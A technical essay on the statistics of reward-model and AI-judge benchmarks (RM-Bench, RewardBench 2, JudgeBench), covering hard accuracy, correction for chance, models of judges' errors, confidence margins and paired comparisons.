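The 2024 scores and later ones may be weighted differently. The Skywork comparison lists a hard accuracy of 62.8% for the older model InternLM2-20B, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 50.7%. Weighting every prompt equally in the 2024 domain results gives about 61% or 62%, so the Skywork table probably uses that weighting for at least some models. Weighting can also change the scores of AI judges. Nandakishore reports that Qwen3-32B scores 72.6% overall on RM-Bench when domains are weighted equally and 76.0% when items are weighted equally.

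### Whether to report hard accuracy alone

Hard accuracy arguably deserves special attention because a language model can often raise its reward during training by writing longer or more elaborate responses. Easy accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness and even rises as it worsens. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat tended to produce language models whose ratings depended less on style.

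On its own, however, a hard accuracy of 60% could describe very different judges:

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some skill, no style bias | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Much skill, strong preference for style | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| No skill, mild preference for plainness | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The length-only experiment shows how easily a developer could exploit this. The modified model's hard accuracy of 72.0% would have put it ahead of every model in the 2024 results, although its content signal was about half that of the original model and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The 2024 results also contain a natural example, a Tulu reward model trained on the Nectar dataset that does no better in maths than a guesser that prefers plain responses. It has the fourth-highest hard accuracy, at 63.6%, but scores 47.8% on normal pairs and 32.1% on easy ones.

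*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports only hard accuracy in its main RM-Bench results. The method leaves most of the reward model unchanged and edits the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. It estimates how strongly the score depends on features such as length and confidence, and reduces that dependence. Across five reward models, average hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

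To guard against overcorrection, *BiasReducer* limits how much each edit may reduce accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs. This makes it less likely that the models simply switched to favouring short responses, but easy and normal accuracy would show directly whether the edits helped them recognise correct responses or only reduced their preference for style. *BiasReducer* gives InternLM2-7B a starting hard accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 45.1% in the 2024 paper, and nearly all of the difference comes from weighting every prompt equally.

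An overall average can't replace the three separate scores. It removes the advantage of a simple style preference, but it doesn't show how a judge behaves when style and correctness conflict. For example, Chen and colleagues report an average of 91.5% for their system, but its hard accuracy could be as low as 74.5% if it got every easy and normal pair right. Publishing all three accuracies for each domain requires no extra judgments and lets readers apply their own weights.

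## Comparing scores from formats with different chance levels

A score of 42% is below chance (50%) when a judge picks between two responses, but well above chance (25%) when it picks among four. To compare such results, evaluators usually rescale each score so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%. This rescaling depends on an assumption about how judges make mistakes, and a different assumption can change the result by ten points or more.

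### Correcting a score for chance

For a score $s$ and a chance level $c$, the usual correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

After correcting for chance, a score of 42% becomes 22.7% if the judge chooses among four responses and −16% if it chooses between two. If all judges on a benchmark have the same chance level, the correction can't change their ranking. It matters only for comparisons between benchmarks, or between judges with different chance levels.

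The correction also needs the right baseline, which can't always be determined from the benchmark's name. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) test a method for training AI judges on benchmarks including RewardBench 2. They split each item with four responses into three pairs and count it as correct only if the judge gets all three right. A judge that flips a coin for each pair passes 12.5% of the items on average, compared with the official baseline of 25%. One of their untrained models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scores 32.7% on safety, which corrects to 23% with the 12.5% baseline but only 10% with the official one. The 25% baseline would still suit a judge that always picks the longer response, because its three verdicts follow from a single ranking of the four responses.

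### Cohen's kappa

The correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the labels use each verdict. For pairs without ties, suppose the correct response comes first in a share $f$ of pairs and the judge picks the first response in a share $q$. Then $p_e$ is $fq + (1-f)(1-q)$, which is the expected accuracy of a content-blind judge.

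Kappa's chance baseline therefore depends on the judge. Suppose the correct response comes first in 60% of pairs and a judge always picks the first one. It scores 60%, or 20% after the simple correction with a 50% baseline. Its kappa is zero, because the expected agreement is also 60%. If the correct response comes first in exactly half of the pairs, the expected agreement is 50% for every judge, and kappa equals the simple correction.

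Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 AI judges. On the first RewardBench, where they randomised the order of the responses, the kappas almost exactly match the values the formula gives from raw agreement. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 agrees with 94.4% of the labels, which should give a kappa of 0.888, and the reported value is 0.886.

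On MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot comparisons with human votes, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points. Most of this gap seems to come from computing the two measures on different sets of items. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). With that baseline, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement on the full set.

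A similar problem probably affects two of the strongest judges on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). Tied or unreadable answers, which may count in one measure but not the other, are a more likely cause than a difference in the agreement expected by chance. Judges that match the labels this often must give the two verdicts in nearly the same proportions, so their chance agreement should be nearly the same too.

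### Judges that either know or guess

The simple correction is exact for a judge that knows the answer to some items and guesses at random on the rest. If it knows a share $k$, its expected score is

$$s = k + (1-k)c$$

Solving for $k$ gives the correction formula, so the corrected score is the share of items that the judge answers without guessing. A judge that scores 90% on pairs answers 80% of the items without guessing and guesses correctly on half of the rest. With four responses per item, it would still answer 80% without guessing but would guess correctly on only a quarter of the rest, so its score would fall five points to 85%.

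Real judges rarely divide items so neatly. A judge may be fairly sure that one response is wrong but unable to choose among the other three. A reward model can score a wrong response only slightly below the correct one. Each additional wrong response then gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

### Judges with graded preferences

A graded model allows for this by extending the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two responses. Suppose the correct response has a score $d$ points above each wrong one. On a pair, the odds of picking it are $e^d$ to 1. Against $N-1$ wrong responses, they are $e^d$ to $N-1$. If pairwise accuracy is $p$, then $e^d = p/(1-p)$, and the probability of picking the correct response among $N$ is

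$$\frac{p}{p + (N-1)(1-p)}$$

For a judge that scores 90% on pairs, this gives $0.9/(0.9 + 3 \times 0.1) = 75\%$ among four responses. Random guessing still gives 25%. The same change of format now lowers the judge's score by 15 points instead of five.

Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical signals, offers a third version. In a forced-choice experiment, a listener might hear several intervals of noise, one of which also contains a faint tone, and has to say which one. The usual model adds normally distributed noise to the perceived strength of each interval and assumes that the listener picks the strongest. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* explains the calculation in words: the signal must produce a particular strength, and each of the $m-1$ noise alternatives must produce a lower one. With $\phi$ for the density of the standard normal distribution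 and $\Phi$ for its cumulative probability, the probability of a correct choice among $N$ is

$$P_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

$d'$ ("d-prime") is the signal's average advantage over the noise, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For pairs, the integral for accuracy reduces to $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. An accuracy of 90% on pairs therefore corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.81, which gives 78% accuracy with four options.

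*A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) tabulates d’ so that researchers don't have to compute the integral. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives almost identical values and proposes an approximation accurate to within 0.25% for several numbers of alternatives.

| Accuracy on pairs | Graded, among four | Normal noise, among four | Know or guess, among four |
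|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 53.7% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 85.0% |

The models can also convert a score among four responses into an equivalent score on pairs. The 42% from the start of this section corresponds to 61% on pairs if the judge either identifies the correct response or guesses, and to 68% if its preferences are graded. The gap between the two estimates grows with the number of responses. A score of 30% among ten, which is typical of reward models on RewardMATH, corresponds to 61% on pairs under the first assumption and 79% under the second.

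The graded and know-or-guess models differ in how evenly they spread skill over the items. The graded formula assumes that the judge has the same 90% chance of choosing correctly on every pair, while the know-or-guess model assumes a 100% chance on some prompts and 50% on the rest. If the graded formula holds for each prompt and no prompt has a pairwise chance below 50%, any other mixture gives a result between 75% and 85%.

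A judge that scores 90% on pairs could score anywhere from 70% to 90% when choosing among four responses, if nothing is assumed about how its errors are distributed across prompts. The score is 70% if the judge loses only one of the three pairwise comparisons on every prompt it fails, and 90% if it loses all three. This range applies when both scores come from the same responses and the judge's verdicts form a ranking, as a reward model's always do.

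If the graded model is right, the simple correction doesn't make formats comparable. The judge that scores 90% on pairs has a corrected score of 80% on pairs and 67% with four options, although its skill is the same. The correction puts guessing at 0% and perfect accuracy at 100% in both formats, but the same score between those points can reflect different levels of skill.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

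Malik and colleagues emphasise that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and present this as evidence that the new benchmark is harder. But going from two responses to four would lower the scores even if the new prompts were no more difficult. Their appendix gives scores on both benchmarks for 17 reward models they trained, so the models above can be tested on the same graders.

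| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Graded prediction | Know-or-guess prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 88.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 83.4% |
| 17 | 87.1% | 65.8% | 69.2% | 80.7% |
| 1 | 83.7% | 68.5% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 77.0% | 49.8% | 52.7% | 65.5% |
| 10 | 67.9% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 51.9% |
| 11 | 54.2% | 22.1% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

Sixteen of the 17 models score above 50% on the first benchmark, and their scores are on average 20.4 points lower on RewardBench 2. The graded formula predicts an average drop of 21.2 points, and the know-or-guess formula predicts 9.9. The graded predictions are off by an average of 3.5 points per model, while the know-or-guess predictions are too high for all 16. The remaining model, number 12, learned to prefer wrong responses, so the know-or-guess formula does not apply to it. The graded formula predicts a score of 8.5% for this model on RewardBench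 2, close to the actual 6.1%.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) provides a second check with AI judges that write out evaluation criteria before deciding. It reports their average scores on the first RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. Three of the judges averaged 74.3%, 71.7% and 76.9% on the first benchmark, and 47.6%, 51.3% and 54.4% on the second. The graded formula predicts 49.1%, 45.8% and 52.6% for the second.

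Converting each RewardBench section score separately and then averaging gives a higher prediction than converting the average score, because the graded formula is curved and the section scores vary. The first judge's four section scores, for example, range from 60.2% to 91.5%. With separate conversion, the predictions for the three judges become 52.0%, 50.0% and 55.7%, which are closer to the actual scores for the second and third judges but further off for the first.

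The graded formula fits well, but the format may not have caused the whole fall. RewardBench 2 also has new prompts, different domains and wrong responses from other sources, and a single score isn't enough to separate the effects of these changes from that of the extra responses. Under the graded model, for example, Model 13's score of 72.6% corresponds to 88.8% on pairs, practically the same as its score on the first benchmark, so the new data would be no harder for it. Under the know-or-guess model, the same score corresponds to 81.7% on pairs, so the harder data would account for about seven points of the fall and the format for about nine.

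The individual results also show that more than the format changed. Model 17 scored 3.4 points higher than model 1 on the first benchmark but 2.7 points lower on the second. Any formula that predicts the second score from the first alone, and gives higher predictions for higher scores, would rank model 17 above model 1 on both.

Scoring the RewardBench 2 responses in both formats would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the data. Each prompt has four responses, which make three pairs when the correct response is matched with each incorrect one. A reward model's evaluation already produces all four scores, so calculating pairwise accuracy would take no further model runs. The effect of the format would be the difference between pairwise and four-way accuracy on these items, and the effect of the data would be the difference between pairwise accuracy here and on the first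 RewardBench.

Calculating pairwise accuracy requires the score of every response, but the item-level collection from Stanford AIMS Lab has only one mark per item. A zero doesn't show whether one wrong response beat the correct one or all three did. A reward model that ranks the correct response first on 72.6% of items could therefore have a pairwise accuracy anywhere from 72.6% to 90.9%, which is too wide a range to decide between the two explanations for model 13. Malik and colleagues promised to release the benchmark's data and code, so anyone with the reward models could produce the missing scores.

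*RMB* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it contains both pairs and longer lists of responses. Su and colleagues ran 15 AI judges on its code and safety parts, and the average score fell from 76.1% on pairs to 59.9% on lists. Individual judges' scores fell by 11.9 to 22.3 points. So the average can fall by about 16 points within one benchmark, although the pairs and lists don't necessarily contain the same responses.

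The result doesn't favour either model of errors. If a judge scores 76.1% on pairs, the graded formula predicts that it will score 61% on lists of three and 51% on lists of four. If the judge instead knows some answers and flips a separate coin for each of the other comparisons, it would score 64% and 58%. Separating the results by list length would test the two models better.

### A reward model close to chance

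Model 11 in the appendix by Malik and colleagues provides an empirical measure of the chance level. It is the better of the two reward models they trained on flipped preferences. The appendix also gives its scores on two parts of PPE, the correctness tests and a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Benchmark | Score of model 11 | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 22.1% | 20.8% | 1.6% |
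| RM-Bench | 50.7% | 50% | 1.4% |
| PPE, human votes | 50.9% | 50% | 1.8% |
| PPE, correctness | 52.1% | 50% | 4.2% |
| RewardBench | 54.2% | 50% | 8.4% |

The model is near the calculated chance level on the first four tests, including RewardBench 2, where the baseline of 20.8% allows for Ties.

Ties also explains most of the error in the graded prediction for this model. If the model scored the predicted 28.3% in the other five domains and 0% in Ties, its average would be 23.6%, much closer to the actual 22.1%. The adjustment matters less for stronger models, since many of them score about as well on Ties as on the other domains.

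Malik and colleagues also used model 11 to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model averaged 54.1% on nine tasks before training and 54.2% afterwards, as one would expect from an uninformative reward. However, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which could come from early in training, before a bad reward had made the model much worse.

Model 11 still does not guess purely at random. On a benchmark with almost 3,000 prompts, guessing would rarely produce 54.2%, so the model probably retains a little information or a shortcut that helps on RewardBench. Its averages could also combine domains where it does well with domains where it scores wrong responses higher than correct ones. A program that assigns random scores would measure the baseline more cleanly, and running it through the same evaluation code many times would take almost no compute.

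### Averages over several benchmarks

Reports on new graders often average scores from benchmarks with different chance levels. Chen and colleagues, for example, rank graders by the unweighted mean of their scores on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The last column of the table below shows the mean after each score is corrected for chance, using a baseline of 25% for RewardBench 2 and 50% for the other two.

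| Grader | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 61.0% |
| RRM-32B | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 61.0% |
| RewardAgent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 82.0% | 80.5% | 66.3% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.0% | 82.2% | 67.1% | 76.1% | 56.9% |

After the correction, the Skywork model's 0.9-point lead over RRM-32B disappears, and the last two graders change places. The correction divides differences by 0.75 on RewardBench 2 and by 0.5 on the other benchmarks. Skywork's 8.1-point advantage on RewardBench 2 therefore grows to 10.8. RRM-32B's advantages of 2.8 and 2.6 points on the other two grow to 5.6 and 5.2, which also add up to 10.8.

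Other reasonable choices put RRM-32B ahead. Using 20.8% as the baseline for RewardBench 2 gives it a lead of 0.2 points. Converting the RewardBench 2 scores into pairwise equivalents with the graded formula and taking an ordinary mean gives it a lead of 0.5 points. Because the order of these two graders depends on the method, neither is clearly better on this evidence. The larger differences in the full comparison are more reliable. Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B, Chen and colleagues' system, leads Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary judging prompt by 2.3 points before correction and 3.7 afterwards.

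The average is harder to correct when it includes JudgeBench, because the baseline for a judge tested in both orders depends on its consistency. If the judge never ties, its baseline is half the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict in both orders. If RRM-32B were tested this way and reversed its verdict on 10% of pairs, its baseline would be 45%, and its corrected mean would rise from 61.0% to 62.4%. A fixed baseline can also make a useful judge look worse than chance. OpenRubrics, another system in the comparison, scored 44.4% on JudgeBench when Chen and colleagues tested it in both orders. Its corrected score is −11% with a baseline of 50% and 26% with a baseline of 25%.

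The column also combines scores from different procedures. Chen and colleagues ran some graders on 620 JudgeBench pairs and copied other scores from earlier papers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) explains that the 620 pairs are the original 350 plus 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For one grader, TIR-Judge-Zero, the RewardBench 2 score leaves out Ties, so its baseline is 25%.

The mean score across the three benchmarks also has a chance level, which depends on how the model guesses. A content-blind reward model would average about 40%. An AI judge that flips a coin would average 32%, because it has only a 25% chance of picking the correct response in both orders on JudgeBench. A judge that always picks the first response would average 24%, provided that the other two benchmarks place the correct response at random.

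Su and colleagues average even more formats. Their headline figure is the mean of 16 benchmark subsets, including RewardBench 2 items split into three pairs, *RMB* lists of various lengths, and JudgeBench pairs in a single random order. A coin flipper would score 50% on twelve of the subsets, 12.5% on two, and between 3% and 25% on the two made of lists, for a mean between 39% and 42%. Their best generalist judge averages 76.1%, far above that, but its JudgeBench scores aren't comparable with those in the table by Chen and colleagues, where a reversed verdict can count as an error.

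## How many test items it takes to beat chance

A chance level is an average over many attempts, and a guesser who takes the test once will usually score a little above or below it. With an expected score of 50%, a guesser's result on JudgeBench's 350 pairs will fall between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. On the 42 coding pairs alone, the range is 35% to 65%. A judge has to score above the range for the set it was tested on before its result counts as evidence of skill.

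### The margin around a chance score

If a guesser is right with probability $c$ on each of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of $c$.

| Test | Items | Chance level | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, all pairs | 350 | 50% | ±5.2 points |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 154 | 50% | ±7.9 |
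| JudgeBench, maths | 56 | 50% | ±13.1 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | 50% | ±15.1 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 25% | ±6.7 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 495 | 25% | ±3.8 |

Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50.00% on coding, or 21 of 42 pairs, and the fifth got 23 right. These results fit guessing, but they would also fit a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. A model guessing at random would get exactly 21 pairs right 12% of the time, and at least four of five independent guessers would do so only about once in 1,000 tries. The models may have made the same choices because they learned from similar preference data, or a fault in the scoring code may have affected several of them. Item-level results would show which explanation is correct.

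On precise instruction following, the leading reward models score around 40%, far outside the margin. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen 7B Instruct, each on a different dataset. Both scored 31.9%, or 51 of 160 prompts, which is borderline.

Random guessing gives an overall RewardBench 2 score of 20.8%, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. The model trained on flipped preferences scored 22.1%, which is within that range. Precise instruction following and maths have 18% of the prompts but cause about 65% of the variance in a guesser's overall score, because each domain counts equally. Adding prompts to these two domains would reduce the margin most.

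The simple formula becomes unreliable with few items or extreme scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually too small below a few hundred items. JudgeBench has a clear example. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got all 42 coding pairs right. Putting its score of 100% into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 42 pairs had proved it infallible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed score $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

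$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For o3-mini, the interval runs from 91.6% to 100%. Some newer benchmarks also report this interval. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, has 767 to 1,074 test questions per domain, and its intervals extend about three percentage points in either direction.

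Evaluators planning a test usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a given amount of skill at the 5% significance level. On pairs with a 50% baseline, this takes about 780 items if the judge's true accuracy is 55%, 194 if it is 60%, and 47 if it is 70%. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would fail to score significantly above chance about three times in four.

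Adding items reduces only sampling error. Doubling the number of prompts won't reduce the effect of systematic mistakes in the labels. Anand derives a similar limit for benchmarks on which a single AI judge scores other systems, where no number of items can remove the error from that judge's particular biases. Many papers don't report even the sampling error. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty.

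### What counts as one item

A judge that sees the same pair in both orders gives two verdicts on one item. JudgeBench's 700 verdicts therefore give 350 marks, and using 700 in the formula would wrongly shrink the margin from 5.2 points to 3.7. If an evaluator averages the two orders instead, each pair gets a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of those 350 marks. A judge that always picks the first response gets 0.5 on every pair, so its standard error is zero.

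Judging the same item repeatedly removes some noise, but it doesn't create new items either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to zero, as JudgeBench does, makes results reproducible. In this example, though, the variance is then the same as with one ordinary answer per question, and repeats no longer reduce it.

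RM-Bench makes nine comparisons per prompt, three of which count towards hard accuracy. Its 129 chat prompts therefore give 387 hard comparisons. If these were independent, the margin around 50% would be 5.0 points. If the three comparisons for a prompt always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 129 independent results and the margin would be 8.6 points.

Even a reward model that scored each prompt's six responses at random would have a margin of 6.0 points rather than five, because the three hard comparisons share responses. Two use the same concise correct response, and two use the same Markdown wrong response. When two comparisons share a response, their results have a correlation of one third. Real margins are probably larger, because the three correct responses are versions of one text, as are the three wrong ones.

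Whether a score counts as below chance can depend on whether the comparisons are independent. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B has a hard accuracy of 43.9% in chat, 6.1 points below 50%. The published chat scores seem to come from 183 prompts, which gives a margin of error of 4.2 points if the comparisons are independent and 7.2 if comparisons from the same prompt always have the same outcome. The score suggests that style misleads the model more often than not if the smaller margin applies, but it could be luck if the larger one does.

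A clustered standard error takes the correlation from the data. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on comparison $i$ of prompt $c$, $\bar s$ for the average and $n$ for the total number of comparisons, Miller's formula reduces to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

If comparisons for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the clustered standard error is larger than the simple one, because it adds up their deviations from the average before squaring. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

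### Comparing two judges on the same items

Two judges scored on the same items get the same mix of easy and hard ones, so some of the luck cancels out when their results are compared. McNemar's test uses this pairing by counting only the items that exactly one judge got right. If the judges are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such an item right.

Skill-RM scored 82.1% on JudgeBench with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 80.8% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. These scores correspond to 509 and 501 correct pairs on the 620-pair version of the benchmark. Whether the eight-pair difference is meaningful depends on how often the two judges disagreed. The last column gives the probability that two equally good judges would differ by at least eight pairs.

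| Pairs only one judge got right | Skill-RM right | Ordinary prompt right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 12% |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 27% |

The gain would be significant at the 5% level only if the two judges differed on at most 12 of the 620 pairs, which seems unlikely for such different procedures. Skill-RM's gain of 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 is more convincing because it exceeds the roughly three-point margin that applies even without pairing.

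How many items a paired comparison needs also depends on how often the two models disagree. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) puts the chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% with 156 pairs at about 90%, which is right if the two models disagree on about 15% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on half of the pairs, and the chance would be about 42%. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, two judges that disagree on 20% of pairs need a true difference of about 6.7 points for an 80% chance of detection.

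When scores combine several domains or several comparisons per prompt, a bootstrap is often easier than a formula. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses one for the 1,753 RewardBench 2 prompts it tests outside Ties. The procedure is:

1. Draw 1,753 prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep both judges' results for each.
2. Recalculate both scores and the difference between them.
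3. Repeat this 2,000 times and record how often the first judge comes out ahead.

The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. On RM-Bench, each draw must keep a prompt's nine comparisons together. If the overall score weights domains equally, drawing prompts separately within each domain is best.

A leaderboard involves many such comparisons. Six judges form 15 pairs, so at a 5% threshold at least one difference has a good chance of looking significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.33% here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis allowed for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

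### Does JudgeBench have enough pairs?

Tan and colleagues tested whether their benchmark was large enough by expanding the knowledge section from 154 pairs to 770. The ranking of six judges stayed the same. The last column of the table gives their scores on the 616 new pairs, assuming that the larger set includes the original 154.

| Judge | 154 pairs | 770 pairs | 616 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
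| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 51.3% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.1% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.1% | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The check supports the broad order, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly first in both sets and the two weakest judges well behind the others. But it doesn't show that 154 pairs are enough to rank judges of similar ability. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct led GPT-4o by one pair in the original set and by 47 in the larger one, so their order in the original set was right partly by luck. The bottom two judges each got 249 of the new pairs right, so their order in the larger set comes entirely from the original 154.

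The check also covers only the largest of the four sections. The 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet include another 31 on coding. Adding them would bring the coding section to 73 pairs and reduce the margin to 11.5 points. Both sets draw on the same collection of coding problems, so an evaluator who combines them should treat pairs from the same problem as one cluster.

### The best of many guessers

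The margins above apply to one judge chosen in advance. Readers of a leaderboard tend to look at the top, and the best of many guessers will score well above the chance level. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate how far above. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ items right, the probability that all $t$ independent guessers do so is $F(k)^t$. The expected score of the best one is

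$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

If 50 judges guess at random on 42 pairs, the best is expected to get about 28 right, or 67%. On 350 pairs, the best is expected to score about 56%. The worst judge's expected score is as far below 50% as the best's is above it, so a single score of 33% on coding isn't good evidence that a judge prefers wrong code.

The best of many judges needs a higher score to beat chance than a single judge does. A judge that guesses at random has a 2.2% chance of getting at least 28 of 42 pairs right, but the chance that at least one of 50 such judges does so is 67%. The best of 50 judges would need 32 correct pairs, or 76%, to beat chance at the 5% level.

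Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models. If 100 models guessed at random, the top score on precise instruction following would be about 34%. The leading models' 40% is well above that, but the borderline 31.9% is below it.

Yauney and Mimno developed the method for a related problem, in which researchers try many prompts and report the best result. They tried up to 200 prompts for each of 288 combinations of model, task and number of worked examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 cases, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of the same number of random guessers. The calculation assumes independent guessers, but reward models trained on similar data make many of the same choices, so 50 of them would produce fewer lucky scores than 50 coin flippers.

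### Two responses or four

Malik and colleagues argue that a 25% baseline leaves more headroom and makes scores near chance more robust. A guesser's score does vary slightly less around 25% than around 50%, with a margin of 6.7 points instead of 7.7 on 160 items. But a useful format also has to separate better judges from worse ones, and how well four responses do that depends on the kind of errors judges make.

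The table gives the number of prompts needed per judge for an 80% chance of telling two judges apart at the 5% level in an unpaired test. The percentages at the top are the judges' accuracies on pairs. The total number of responses is in brackets. The rows for four responses use the two models of error from the previous section.

| Format | 50% or 55% | 90% or 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 1,562 (3,124) | 432 (864) |
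| Four responses, graded | 1,981 (7,924) | 186 (744) |
| Four responses, know or guess | 568 (2,272) | 275 (1,100) |

The argument about headroom holds for strong judges. Telling 90% from 95% accuracy on pairs takes 2.3 times fewer prompts with four responses under the graded model, and 1.6 times fewer if judges either know the answer or guess. Near chance, using four responses cuts the number of prompts by a factor of almost three if judges know or guess, but raises it by a factor of 1.3 under the graded model. In the graded model, an improvement from 50% to 55% on pairs raises the four-way score by only four points, from 25% to 29%, whereas an improvement from 90% to 95% raises it by 11. The graded formula fitted the reward models tested on both RewardBench versions much better, so the claim about robustness near chance is doubtful for reward models.

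Items with four responses also take longer to read, and someone has to find three wrong responses for every prompt. Per response read, their advantage for strong judges shrinks to about 16% under the graded model and becomes a disadvantage under the know-or-guess model, in which judges either know the answer or guess. For judges near chance, four-response items require 2.5 times as much reading under the graded model and about a quarter less under the know-or-guess model.

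Much of the loss near chance comes from the scoring rule, which gives a zero whether the correct response ranks second or last. Scoring the same responses as three pairs would keep that information. Under the graded model, with pairs clustered by prompt, telling 50% from 55% would then take about 860 prompts instead of 1,981.

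## Which judges rise and fall when the format changes

Reward models rank higher against AI judges when a benchmark shows each pair in both orders and counts a reversed verdict as wrong than when it takes a single verdict per pair. In the 2024 JudgeBench results, this difference in format accounts for the reward models' whole lead over the most comparable AI judges. Among AI judges, the same rule change spreads the scores out but barely alters the ranking.

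### Why formats favour different kinds of judge

An AI judge can reverse its verdict when the order of the responses changes, it can declare a tie, and some of its answers may be unusable. A reward model can't reverse its verdict this way and rarely ties, so a rule that penalises these outcomes lowers AI judges' scores but barely affects those of reward models.

Ties may have lowered ChatEval's score on JudgeBench. In this system, two copies of GPT-4o discuss the responses, one as a critic and the other as a member of the general public. Each then rates both responses from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher average wins. ChatEval scored 34.0%, whereas GPT-4o scored 56.6% when it gave a verdict directly. Whole-number ratings tie easily, and JudgeBench counts a pair as wrong if it ties in both orders of the responses. The discussion may also have made the judgments worse.

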